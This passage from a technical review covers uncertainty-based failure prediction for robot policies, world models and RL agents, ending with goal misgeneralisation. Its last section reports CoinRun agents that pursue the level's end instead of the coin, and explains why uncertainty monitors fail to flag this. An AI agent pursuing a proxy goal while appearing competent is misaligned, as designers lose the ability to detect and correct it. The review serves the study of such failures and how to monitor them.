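- **Axes.** Each action dimension has its own weight between 1 and 10. An automatic search chooses these weights, *α* and the window length to maximise the AUROC on half of the rollouts.

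The table gives the AUROC for failure on the other half.

| Score | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.845 | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.468 |
| Mean with motion weights | 0.847 | 0.567 | 0.670 | 0.508 |
| Windowed maximum | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.837 | 0.699 |
| Windowed maximum with motion weights | 0.919 | 0.772 | 0.841 | 0.738 |
| Windowed maximum with motion and axis weights | 0.936 | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.838 |

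Most of the improvement comes from the window. On Long, windows of 50 to 90 steps worked best, which suggests that the informative periods last seconds rather than a few steps. The highest single values predicted less well than the mean, as in the invented example.

The case for the motion weights is weaker. Tang and colleagues argue that uncertainty matters more when the robot's commands oscillate, but on Object and Goal the search selected *α* = 0.05, which makes uncertainty during a reversal count a nineteenth as much as during steady movement. The settings from Spatial, with *α* = 0.95, did about as well on those two suites (0.780 and 0.819), so this weight probably matters little there. The axis weights are more consistent. The gripper got the maximum weight in every suite, which makes sense if many failures happen during a grasp.

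### Failed rollouts last longer

These results come from complete rollouts, so they have the same problem as Hung and colleagues' peak scores. LIBERO also stops a rollout at success, so failed rollouts contain more windows in which a high value can occur. Extra length alone doesn't raise the mean, so some of the windowed maximum's advantage over the mean may reflect rollout length.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how large this effect can be in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*. They ran OpenVLA-OFT, which chooses eight movements at each decision, 500 times on Spatial. The median success took 13 decisions and the median failure 28, and the number of decisions alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000. They then computed windowed maxima for four scores, first over the whole rollout and then over only the first five decisions, which every rollout reached.

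| What the score compares | AUROC, whole rollout | AUROC, first five decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under rephrased instructions | 0.836 | 0.480 |
| Actions for slightly altered camera images | 0.959 | 0.444 |
| Actions with noise inside the network | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| Successive plans | 1.000 | 0.629 |

Only 14 of the 500 rollouts failed, so the values in the last column are imprecise, and each is compatible with guessing. Even so, values of 1.000 on whole rollouts are not evidence that a score could have predicted the failures.

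### Confidence over the course of a task

Zollo and Zemel measured calibration before the first action, and for OpenVLA and its 8-bit version on the three shorter suites they also measured it at 100 points through each rollout. In all six combinations of model and suite, the ECE and the Brier score improved sharply until about halfway through the rollout, then levelled off or returned towards their starting values. UniVLA's calibration also improved at first and then got worse.

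The early improvement is consistent with the policy gaining useful information as it moves. The gap in average confidence between successful and failed rollouts was usually widest around the midpoint. It closed again near the end because a token probability concerns the next action rather than the outcome. For example, once a robot has knocked over a bottle and can't pick it up again, the probability of success is close to zero, but the policy may still be nearly certain about how to move its arm next.

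Two attempts to put a wine bottle on a rack show why confidence later in a task can help predict success. In both, the robot's confidence started low and then rose. In the failed attempt, it dropped sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, before the robot knocked the bottle over. In the successful one, it stayed higher. A drop doesn't reliably indicate failure, though, because confidence also fell during the grasp in another successful attempt.

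Zollo and Zemel compared three ways to use the confidence values available at a given moment:

| Confidence used | Effect |
|---|---|
| Current step | Best calibrated around the middle, then level or worse |
| Average of the last five steps | Better Brier score around the middle, but not always a better ECE |
| Average of all steps so far | Brier score improves throughout, but ECE generally gets worse |

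The running average separates successes from failures better because it retains a failed rollout's earlier low confidence. But it is a worse estimate of the probability of success, because averaging compresses the values into a narrow, high range. Near the end, the rollouts with the lowest average confidence almost never succeeded, yet their average was still high.

The midpoint result depends on how Zollo and Zemel measured progress. They divided the current step by the final length of the rollout, which a robot cannot know mid-task. They acknowledge this and suggest estimating progress from elapsed time or from the scene. The measure also compares different moments in successes and failures. Based on Li and colleagues' median lengths, a typical success has finished by the time a typical failure reaches its midpoint, at decision 14. Some of the improvement at the midpoint may therefore come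 from rollouts that have already gone wrong.

### Training a forecast for every step

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, train a separate network to forecast success throughout the rollout. They judge it with a Brier score for each step *t*:

E[(*f*(*h*ₜ) − *Y*)²]

Here *h*ₜ is the history up to that step, *f* is the forecast and *Y* is the final outcome. The best possible forecast is the probability of success given the history. In reinforcement learning, this is the policy's *value function* if the only reward is 1 for success.

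Raw action probabilities do not estimate this quantity, because a policy can be uncertain about a choice that does not affect success, such as whether to open an empty gripper on the way to an object.

The usual way to train such a forecast pulls its value at every step directly towards the final outcome. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use *temporal-difference* training instead. For a rollout of *T* steps with outcome *y*, the loss is

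Σₜ (*f*(*h*ₜ) − *f*(*h*ₜ₊₁))² + (*f*(*h*_T) − *y*)²

where the sum runs over every step before the last. Each forecast moves towards the next one, and only the last moves directly towards the outcome. To keep training stable, the next step's forecast comes from an older copy of the network that changes only periodically.

For example, suppose ten recorded rollouts reach the same position above a drawer handle, and six of them succeed. One of the six got there by an unusual route. Training on outcomes pulls the forecast for that route towards 100%, because the only example succeeded. Temporal-difference training pulls it towards the forecast for the position above the handle, which is about 60% because it also reflects the other nine rollouts.

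The next table compares the two kinds of training on tasks that the forecasting network was not trained on. The network receives only action or token probabilities, but it has a memory of earlier steps. The constant forecast is the overall success rate.

| Policy and setting | Brier, outcome training | Brier, temporal difference | Brier, constant | AUROC, outcome training | AUROC, temporal difference |
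|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Long | 0.206 | 0.197 | 0.250 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO Long | 0.152 | 0.107 | 0.085 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO Long | 0.158 | 0.141 | 0.240 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.344 | 0.192 | 0.248 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.243 | 0.228 | 0.250 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

Temporal-difference training lowered the Brier score in every row. For UniVLA, which succeeded in 90.6% of rollouts, the forecast was still worse than the constant forecast. The gain on the WidowX arm is the most convincing, because all of those rollouts last exactly 50 steps. On LIBERO, a network with a memory could learn that a rollout that has run for a long time will probably fail.

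The effect on ranking was less consistent. When the network received the policy's internal representations instead of probabilities, temporal-difference training raised the AUROC in three of six settings and lowered it in the other three. With a simpler network that took only the current step as input, this training lowered the AUROC in all six.

To prevent rollout length from affecting the AUROC, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues cut every rollout to the length of the shortest one for the same task. OpenVLA's raw probabilities and entropies then had AUROCs of only 0.47 to 0.56 on unseen Long tasks. Tang and colleagues' windowed maximum reached 0.70 with the same policy and suite, but on complete rollouts. The comparison is rough because the uncertainty measures differ, but it is consistent with the suspicion that much of the separation between successes and failures appears late or comes from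 length.

The trained forecast must be trained on recorded successes and failures, and it does not transfer to a new robot. A network trained on OpenVLA's LIBERO rollouts had an AUROC of 0.54 on the WidowX arm, even though the same policy architecture controlled the arm.

### Before the failure or after it

In the invented example, the failed rollout looks safer than the successful one until the spike begins. The ten-step maximum is 0.9 whether the object falls at the end of the spike or the fall causes the spike, but a monitor has a few steps to react before the fall only in the first case.

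Smoothing makes early warning harder because a moving average takes several steps to respond. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two detectors. One raises alarms earlier, which the paper attributes to its needing neither smoothing nor erratic movement.

Li and colleagues looked for early signals on a version of Spatial with an extra mug in the scene, where 51 of 500 rollouts failed. At each decision, they compared only the rollouts that were still running, so length could not reveal the outcome. Disagreement between rephrased instructions had an AUROC of about 0.60 to 0.62 in each of the first seven decisions, while the other scores were no better than guessing. By about the twelfth decision, noise inside the network and changes of plan had higher AUROCs, of 0.70 to 0.79. By then, many successful rollouts were nearly finished or already over, and the ones still running were unusually slow, so they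 may differ from the rest.

Language-model agents that carry out long tasks on a computer show a similar delay. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), none of five uncertainty measures had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through a task, and all were still below 0.70 when the task was 90% complete. The best measure reached 0.85, but only at completion.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, distinguish warning of a failure from recognizing one that is already apparent. They used a Gemini model to mark the point in each failed rollout when the decisive mistake became apparent, or when a person would have taken over. An alarm counts only if it comes no later than that point. They measure the share of failures detected in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would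 score at most 20%.

Their own detector is a network trained on the policy's internal representations and labelled failures, rather than a raw uncertainty score. It learns only from the steps up to each failure, because later steps would teach it to recognise scenes where the task has already failed. Other labelling schemes gave worse early detection on LIBERO-X, a larger and more varied relative of LIBERO. On unseen tasks, the detector scored 39–48% in simulation but only 26% on a real arm. STAC, which compares successive plans and needs no training, scored 18–36% in the same simulated tests.

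The time available for a warning depends on the type of mistake. On LIBERO-X, the robot went for the wrong object after an average of 5.8 seconds, while errors in placing an object came after 21.9 seconds. On the real arm, more than half of the failures were failed grasps, which came after an average of 4.7 seconds.

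## Why can a learner be confident far from its training data?

Sometimes no warning comes at all, because the learner's uncertainty stays low while its predictions are wrong. A straight line is enough to show how this happens. Suppose an engineer fits one to 100 points spread evenly over *x* from −1 to 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. In truth, *y* equals *x* up to *x* = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. For instance, *x* might be a pole's weight on some scale, and *y* the demonstrator's torque, which stops rising when the motor reaches its limit. The standard deviation of the fitted line is

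0.1 · √(1/100 + *x*²/34)

where 34 is the sum of the squared *x* values. The table leaves out the small random error in the fit.

| *x* | Predicted *y* | Standard deviation | True *y* | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.020 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.036 | 1 | 28 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.052 | 1 | 38 |

The uncertainty grows with distance from the data, so it ranks these points correctly, but at *x* = 3 it is far too small. The calculation is correct, and 0.052 would be the right value if the true relation were a straight line. The formula accounts for uncertainty about the line's slope and height, but not about whether the relation is a line.

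More data of the same kind makes the overconfidence worse. With 10,000 points, the standard deviation at *x* = 3 falls to about 0.005, so the error is about 380 standard deviations. An ensemble would not help either, because only one line minimises the squared error. Five lines fitted to the same points would be identical, and their disagreement would be zero.

The prediction at *x* = 3 is an example of *confident extrapolation*, a wrong prediction made outside the training data with low uncertainty. A neural network's design and training also make some predictions beyond the data more likely than others, even though the network doesn't assume a straight line. Römer and colleagues warn that large robot policies tend to produce erratic actions with high confidence in unfamiliar scenes.

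### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

For squared error, a model's expected error has three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Variance is how much the prediction would change with a different training set or random start. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions from all possible training sets and random starts. At *x* = 3, the line's prediction has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of only 0.003.

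An ensemble's disagreement measures none of the networks' bias. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, argue that it also misses some of the variance, because the networks usually train on the same data. They trained ten networks on a curve with a complicated, almost noiseless left side. The networks smoothed over the complicated part, even though it was within the range of the training data. They disagreed little there, and their noise estimates were too high because they included the networks' systematic error.

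Jiménez and colleagues measured the missing variance by drawing 20 datasets from the same source and training ten networks on each. The predictions varied more across all these networks than within the single ensemble. The researchers advise treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for bias separately on held-out data. For the line, though, held-out points between −1 and 1 would not reveal the bias.

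Networks can also agree because training leads them to the same solution. Measuring their disagreement doesn't involve comparing an input with the training inputs, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out in a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations. Disagreement reveals an unfamiliar input only if the networks happen to respond to it differently. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that graph neural networks, which process data about linked points, often don't. The networks had different weights but computed nearly the same function, even when conditions changed and their errors grew.

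Larger models may make this worse. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) suggests that a large model behaves like an average of many smaller ones. If each large model averages 100 independent predictors, the variance between large models is a hundredth of the variance between the small predictors, while any error shared by all the predictors stays the same size. The paper demonstrates this with random forests, which average many decision trees: adding trees to each forest steadily reduced the disagreement between forests. This is a reason to expect robot policies with billions of parameters to disagree little, although the disagreement between Römer and colleagues' fine-tuned copies was still large enough to rank tasks.

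Abe, Buchanan and colleagues found in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) that diversity among the networks added little to an ensemble's uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data, and that a single larger network could match them. Ensembles are still the usual standard. According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), they have consistently beaten approximate Bayesian methods in independent benchmarks, although their lead narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated.

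### What networks do very far from the data

Many networks consist of *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into a finite number of regions and its outputs are linear functions of the input within each region.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that as an input to a ReLU classifier moves outwards in a straight line, the predicted probability of one class approaches 100%. The input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the score for each class changes at its own constant rate. The gap between the highest score and the rest therefore grows without limit. The result holds for almost every direction, as long as no two classes have identical rates in that region.

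For example, suppose a controller chooses between "left" and "right", and the score for "left" exceeds the score for "right" by 0.5 per unit of distance. The probability of "left" is then 73% at a distance of 2, 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20. Dividing all the scores by a constant greater than 1, a common way to calibrate a classifier, only means that the controller reaches the same confidence at a greater distance.

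Confidence can also fall far from the training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that, on eight image and text datasets, predictions drifted towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, that is the overall frequency of each class, so its confidence falls. Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the signal inside the network, which shrinks from layer to layer because unfamiliar inputs match the layers' weights less well. Eventually, the network's constant terms determine the output.

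The two results are compatible. Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, so, as they acknowledge, it does not apply directly to images, where pixel brightness has a maximum. It also does not cover the attention layers in vision-language-action policies, which are not piecewise linear. Kang and colleagues studied realistic changes to images and text and report exceptions, such as images altered to fool a classifier.

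A drift towards a constant would lower some uncertainty scores and raise others. Suppose the average demonstrated torque is 0.2 and a very unfamiliar pole needs 1.5. Every network in an ensemble would drift towards 0.2, so their disagreement would shrink even though they were all wrong. A single network that also outputs a spread would drift towards the wide spread of all the demonstrated torques, so its uncertainty would rise. This is an inference from the classifier and regression results, since Kang and colleagues left imitation learning to future work.

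### Gaps between groups of demonstrations

Bayes-by-Backprop, the pendulum controller's method, usually lets each weight vary independently, which can make it overconfident even between two groups of training data. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved a limit on the uncertainty that independent, normally distributed weights can represent in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If two inputs are on opposite sides of the origin, and a third lies on the line between them and closer to the origin than either, the output variance at the third is at most the sum of the variances at the other two. With dropout, it is at most the larger of the two, provided dropout is not applied to the inputs.

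Suppose the variance is 0.01 for both light and heavy poles, and the engineer has scaled the inputs so that medium poles lie near the origin. Then, regardless of the training or the choice of prior, the variance for a medium pole is at most 0.02 with independent weights and 0.01 with dropout.

The proof for dropout is short. The network's output is a weighted sum of its hidden units, and the weights vary independently, so

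Var(*f*(*x*)) = Σᵢ Var(*w*ᵢ) · *h*ᵢ(*x*)² + Var(*b*)

where *h*ᵢ is the output of hidden unit *i*, *w*ᵢ is its weight and *b* is a constant term. Each *h*ᵢ is zero on one side of a boundary and rises in a straight line on the other, so its square is flat and then curves upwards. A sum of such curves cannot have a hump in the middle. Producing a hump would require weights whose variations cancel near the data but not between the groups, and independent weights cannot do this. In Bayes-by-Backprop the first layer varies too, which makes the proof longer and the limit slightly looser.

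Foong and colleagues also proved that networks with two or more hidden layers can represent a hump in uncertainty, but training did not produce one in their experiments. The standard deviations between two groups of data were often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. Training even removed the hump from networks that started with one.

Confidence far from the training data can do severe harm when a learner uses its uncertainty to choose its own training data. Foong and colleagues tested this on a dataset of 11,934 examples about naval propulsion. Each method started with five random examples and then added 50 more, one at a time, always taking the remaining example with the most uncertain prediction. The table gives each method's prediction error, scaled so that always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

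| Method | Hidden layers | Error, most uncertain examples | Error, random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process reference | 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Independent weights | 1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Dropout | 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Gaussian process reference | 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Independent weights | 4 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The reference is the exact calculation for an infinitely wide network. The network with one hidden layer and independent weights chose no examples from many of the clusters in the data, including all those nearest the centre.

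Thakur and colleagues' plot of uncertainty against reward does not test for this weakness, because the network had demonstrations with only one pole. The problem could arise later, when the controller has demonstrations with light and heavy poles and the rule is used to decide whether it also needs demonstrations with a medium pole.

### Different inputs with the same features

Scores based on distance from the training data seem to avoid these problems, but they fail if a network maps very different inputs to nearly the same internal representations, or features. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) study this problem, called *feature collapse*, in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*.

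Suppose a pendulum controller uses camera images, and every pole in its training data was equally thick. Its features may keep the pole's angle and speed but discard its thickness, which never helped to predict the torque. A thick, heavy pole at a familiar angle would then have the same features as a training image, so the Gaussian-process variance would be about 0.001, as low as if this situation had been in the training data.

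Van Amersfoort and colleagues studied networks trained together with a Gaussian process on their features, and found that the training objective itself encourages collapse. The objective includes the logarithm of the determinant of *K* + *σ*²*I*, where *K* contains the similarities between training inputs and *σ*² is the noise variance. A lower value of this term improves the objective. For two inputs with similarity *k*, the determinant is (1 + *σ*²)² − *k*². With *σ*² = 0.01, its logarithm is 0.02 when *k* = 0 and −3.2 when *k* = 0.99. Moving the features closer together therefore improves the objective.

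In one test, a classifier trained on photographs of animals and vehicles had to distinguish them from pictures of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.498, no better than guessing, without a constraint on the features, and 0.959 with a constraint that preserves distances. Accuracy on the animal and vehicle photographs was 93.6% without the constraint and 95.7% with it, so high accuracy is not evidence that the features have avoided collapse. The two versions also used different network designs, so the constraint may not account for the whole improvement.

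### World models that return to familiar scenes

More recent tests have found related failures in *world models*, which here means dynamics models that work from camera images. These models compress each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict future latent states.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks. They describe how, given an unfamiliar maze, the model can place the agent and the goal correctly but substitute the walls of a maze from its training data. It then makes its predictions for the wrong maze.

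The same pull toward the training data can affect the predictions. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) studied a widely used type of world model on four simulated tasks, using the disagreement between five predictors as the uncertainty score. The score captured uncertainty about a single step, but over longer imagined rollouts the latent states drifted back to regions that the training data covered well. The disagreement then fell even though the rollout no longer matched the simulator. For example, a model might imagine that a fallen robot is soon running again, and all five predictors would agree on each step because the training data covers running well.

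A comparison model that used joint positions and velocities instead of images became unstable and showed high disagreement far from its data. This fits the walking-robot results, where disagreement rose with error. Berger and colleagues describe their evidence for the drift as qualitative. They also found that the world model overestimated returns when the familiar regions had high reward. A planner could exploit this error, and an uncertainty penalty would not detect it.

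*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) treats high ensemble disagreement in a world model as a sign of unseen hazards. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested this safety score on a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and it stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

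They found the same problem on a real arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When they fed the world model observations that were ten steps (about 0.7 seconds) old, its predictions were wrong, but the disagreement stayed low in the run they show. They suspect that the old observations still resembled its training data. The score did respond when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan. In a more complicated simulated task, the same type of score crossed its threshold so often that the robot stalled.

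Hansen and Wang are more optimistic. They tested three signals that need no extra training:

- how much a predicted latent state changes when the model turns it into an image and encodes it again
- how much the prediction shifts during the last steps of its calculation
- how much predictions differ when they start from different random noise

All three signals rose with the prediction error across 9,000 test sequences, after a correction for scenes with a lot of movement. But those sequences came from the training tasks, so they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar scenes. The re-encoding signal might also miss a wrong maze that exactly matches one from training, because such an image could pass through the model unchanged.

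### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy for feature collapse is to constrain the features *f* during training so that

*L*₁‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *L*₂‖*x* − *x*′‖

for any two inputs. The lower limit stops different inputs from sharing the same features, and the upper limit stops tiny changes from causing large jumps. *Spectral normalisation* helps to achieve this by limiting how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. It works together with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the layer's own contribution stretches differences by at most *c*, with *c* below 1, the sum multiplies every distance by something between 1 − *c* and 1 + *c*.

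This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With *c* = 0.5, one layer preserves at least half of any distance, but 20 layers are guaranteed to preserve only about a millionth of it. Real networks may preserve much more.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues' constrained model ran only 3% slower than an ordinary classifier. The main drawback of adding the constraint to an existing robot policy is that the policy must be retrained. Keller and colleagues left the constraint out to avoid this, so their kernel heads depend on whatever differences the policy's features preserve. KV-CTX, for example, missed the 3 cm error in the arm's position.

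Preserving distances between inputs also helps only if those distances reflect differences that matter for the task. Moving a camera slightly can change thousands of pixels, while a small obstacle in the robot's path changes only a few. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) found that enforcing distances more strongly did not reliably improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs, and suggests that ordinary distances between images mean little. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes the earlier distance-based methods as less accurate than deep ensembles, but Keller and colleagues cite other comparisons in which such methods matched or beat ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

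Another remedy is to put a prior on functions instead of weights, as a Gaussian process does. Instead of assuming that the function is a straight line, this assumes how smooth it is, which the bandwidth *ℓ* sets. The table shows a Gaussian process with a prior variance of 1 applied to the data from the opening example.

| Bandwidth *ℓ* | Similarity of *x* = 3 to the nearest data | Prediction at *x* = 3 | Standard deviation | Error in standard deviations |
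|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | about 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.92 | about 2.5 | 0.18 | more than 8 |

With the short bandwidth, *x* = 3 counts as far from the data and the prediction returns to the prior, but with the long one it counts as close and the process is almost as overconfident as the line. All the data lie at or below *x* = 1, so they cannot show which bandwidth suits the region beyond.

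Keller and colleagues point out that, without the noise term, the square root of the kernel variance at an input is the largest error that interpolation can make there, for any function that is smooth enough by the kernel's measure. The guarantee does not cover functions with sharp corners, which are not smooth enough, such as the torque at the motor's limit.

Very large datasets require approximations to a Gaussian process, and some of these are again confident far from the data. The distance-aware method SNGP uses a fixed number of random features, so it is essentially the line from the opening example with more terms. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained it on 1,000 points and then on a million. With a million, its uncertainty was as low in regions without data as in regions with data. Their own method summarises the data with a small set of representative points, and its uncertainty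 stayed high where there were no data.

Hein and colleagues changed the training data instead. They filled half of each training batch with noise images and trained the classifier to give every class the same probability on them. This also lowered its confidence on unfamiliar photographs. However, the engineer has to guess what unfamiliar inputs will look like, and noise may not resemble what a robot will encounter.

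Kang and colleagues used the drift towards a constant to make a classifier cautious. Their network predicts the reward for each possible response, where a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −4, and declining to answer earns 0. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming a class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. A network whose predictions drift towards these averages will decline to answer, and in the experiments it did so more often as the images became less familiar. A standard classifier almost never declined. A robot would need a safe default action for this to work, and the average demonstrated torque may not be safe.

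Cao and Bansal's remedy is to measure the distance between each predicted latent state and the one inferred from the robot's next observation. This error signal rose sharply when the car entered the slippery zone, while the ensemble's disagreement did not. But the error signal can respond only after a prediction has been wrong, so it cannot forecast the first mistake.

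## Can uncertainty reveal that a learner has learned the wrong goal?

A learner can also predict its surroundings well and act skilfully but still fail, because training taught it to do something other than what its designers wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which is the only reward in the game.

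Langosco and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent with PPO, a standard algorithm, on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but behaves as if it were pursuing a different reward from the one in training. For example, if the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level in a game, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earn the same reward, so the reward does not distinguish between them.

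The agent's own forecast of success doesn't reveal the wrong goal either. PPO also trains a *critic* to estimate the value function, which here amounts to forecasting whether the agent will get the coin. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic can therefore forecast success for an agent that has already missed the coin.

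### Uncertainty about actions and about goals

Suppose the agent has just passed a coin. A policy that pursues the coin would go left with 95% probability, and one that pursues the end of the level would go right with 95% probability. Both fit the training levels perfectly. The mutual information used in the driving tests measures how much they disagree. The average of the two policies is 50% left and 50% right, which has an entropy of 0.69, while each policy alone has an entropy of 0.20. The mutual information is the difference, 0.49, which is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the goal.

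The trained agent contains only the second policy. Its entropy is low, at 0.20, and this is justified because going right is the way to reach the end. Entropy here measures the agent's uncertainty about how to act, not about what the designers wanted.

An ensemble would reveal the ambiguity only if its members had learned different goals. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in agents trained from different random seeds, so five separately trained agents would probably agree and all run to the right.

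### An agent that can ask for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether uncertainty could still help a CoinRun agent. They paired the agent with an expert, a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent's uncertainty passed a threshold, the expert chose the action for that step. They ran each method on 1,000 levels.

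Five of the scores came from the agent's action distribution. The network gives each action a raw number, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The agent asked for help if one of these was too low, or, for entropy, too high:

- the probability of the most probable action
- the highest logit
- the probability of the action the agent had sampled
- the logit of that action
- the entropy of the whole distribution.

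The thresholds came from the training levels. With the threshold at the 20th percentile of the first score, for example, the agent asks whenever its highest probability is lower than it was in 80% of training steps.

With every score, the agent got the coin more often than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely, and the five scores performed about equally well. But the agent rarely asked when it came across the coin. It mostly asked after it had missed the coin and reached the far wall. In training, a level ended with a reward at that point, so standing at the wall with no coin was a new situation.

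The request rates also suggest that moving the coin hardly changed the agent's overall uncertainty. A threshold set at a given percentile of the training scores triggered requests on nearly the same percentage of steps in the test levels. If the agent had been much less certain in those levels, a threshold at the 20th percentile would have triggered requests on far more than 20% of steps.

Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, Deep-SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar inputs into a small sphere and scores a new input by its distance from the centre. They gave one version the raw game images and another the features from the next-to-last layer of the agent's network. The version with the agent's features clearly beat the action-based scores, while the version with raw images barely did. They suggest that a coin takes up too few pixels in the raw images to stand out from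 the changing backgrounds and monsters.

A much simpler method, asking at random with the same probability at every step, roughly equalled the detector and clearly beat all the action-based scores.

Timing can explain this. Suppose a level takes 100 steps, and the agent needs help in the ten steps around the coin. If it requests help with 10% probability at each step, the chance of at least one request in those ten steps is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If it makes all ten requests at the far wall, the chance is zero. The detector that used the agent's features also spread its requests through the level, and Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between those requests and the appearance of the coin. Its advantage over the action-based scores may therefore have come from requesting help earlier, not from detecting that anything was wrong.

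If an agent that asks an expert for help when its uncertainty score is high outperforms one that never asks, this is weak evidence that the score is useful, because an expert's actions help even at random moments. The fair comparison is with an agent that asks at random, at the same rate.

### Is the coin missing from the agent's features?

Trinh and colleagues trained two helper networks directly on the test levels to find out how much better the requests could be. At each step, a helper decided whether the agent or the expert should act. Both helpers far outperformed every other method, as well as the expert playing alone. They could not be used in a real deployment, because they learned from rewards in the test levels.

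| What the helper receives | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper with raw images consistently called on the expert when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. The helper with the agent's features did so near ledges, wherever the coin was. Calling on the expert near ledges worked because many test levels had a coin on a ledge, where the expert's choice of jump determined whether the agent landed on it.

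Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. In training, the position of the end wall always determined the coin's position, so the network could succeed without detecting the coin. The result resembles feature collapse, and no uncertainty score computed from such features could respond to a misplaced coin.

The evidence for this diagnosis is indirect. The second helper found a good strategy that ignored the coin, but the features could still contain information about it. A more direct test would be to train a small network to read the coin's position from the features.

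The network may also represent the coin in one layer but not in a later one. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined another PPO agent, trained on an earlier version of CoinRun that also had the coin at the end of each level. They found a feature that responded to coins in the third of the five convolutional layers that process the image. This does not contradict Trinh and colleagues' finding, because the agent had a different network, but a detector that reads only the next-to-last layer could miss such a feature.

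In a related game, the agent clearly represents the object it sometimes ignores. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese could later be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

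Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 at one point in the network, that track the cheese's location. They replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. This changed the agent's most probable action where the two routes split in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The network therefore uses this information to choose actions.

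So a missing feature is not the only cause of goal misgeneralisation. The training levels may explain the difference between the games. The cheese could be anywhere in a five-by-five region, so the agent had to locate it, whereas the coin was always beside the wall. Repeating Trinh and colleagues' experiment on the maze agent would show whether uncertainty gives an earlier warning when the features include the goal.

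### Beyond one game

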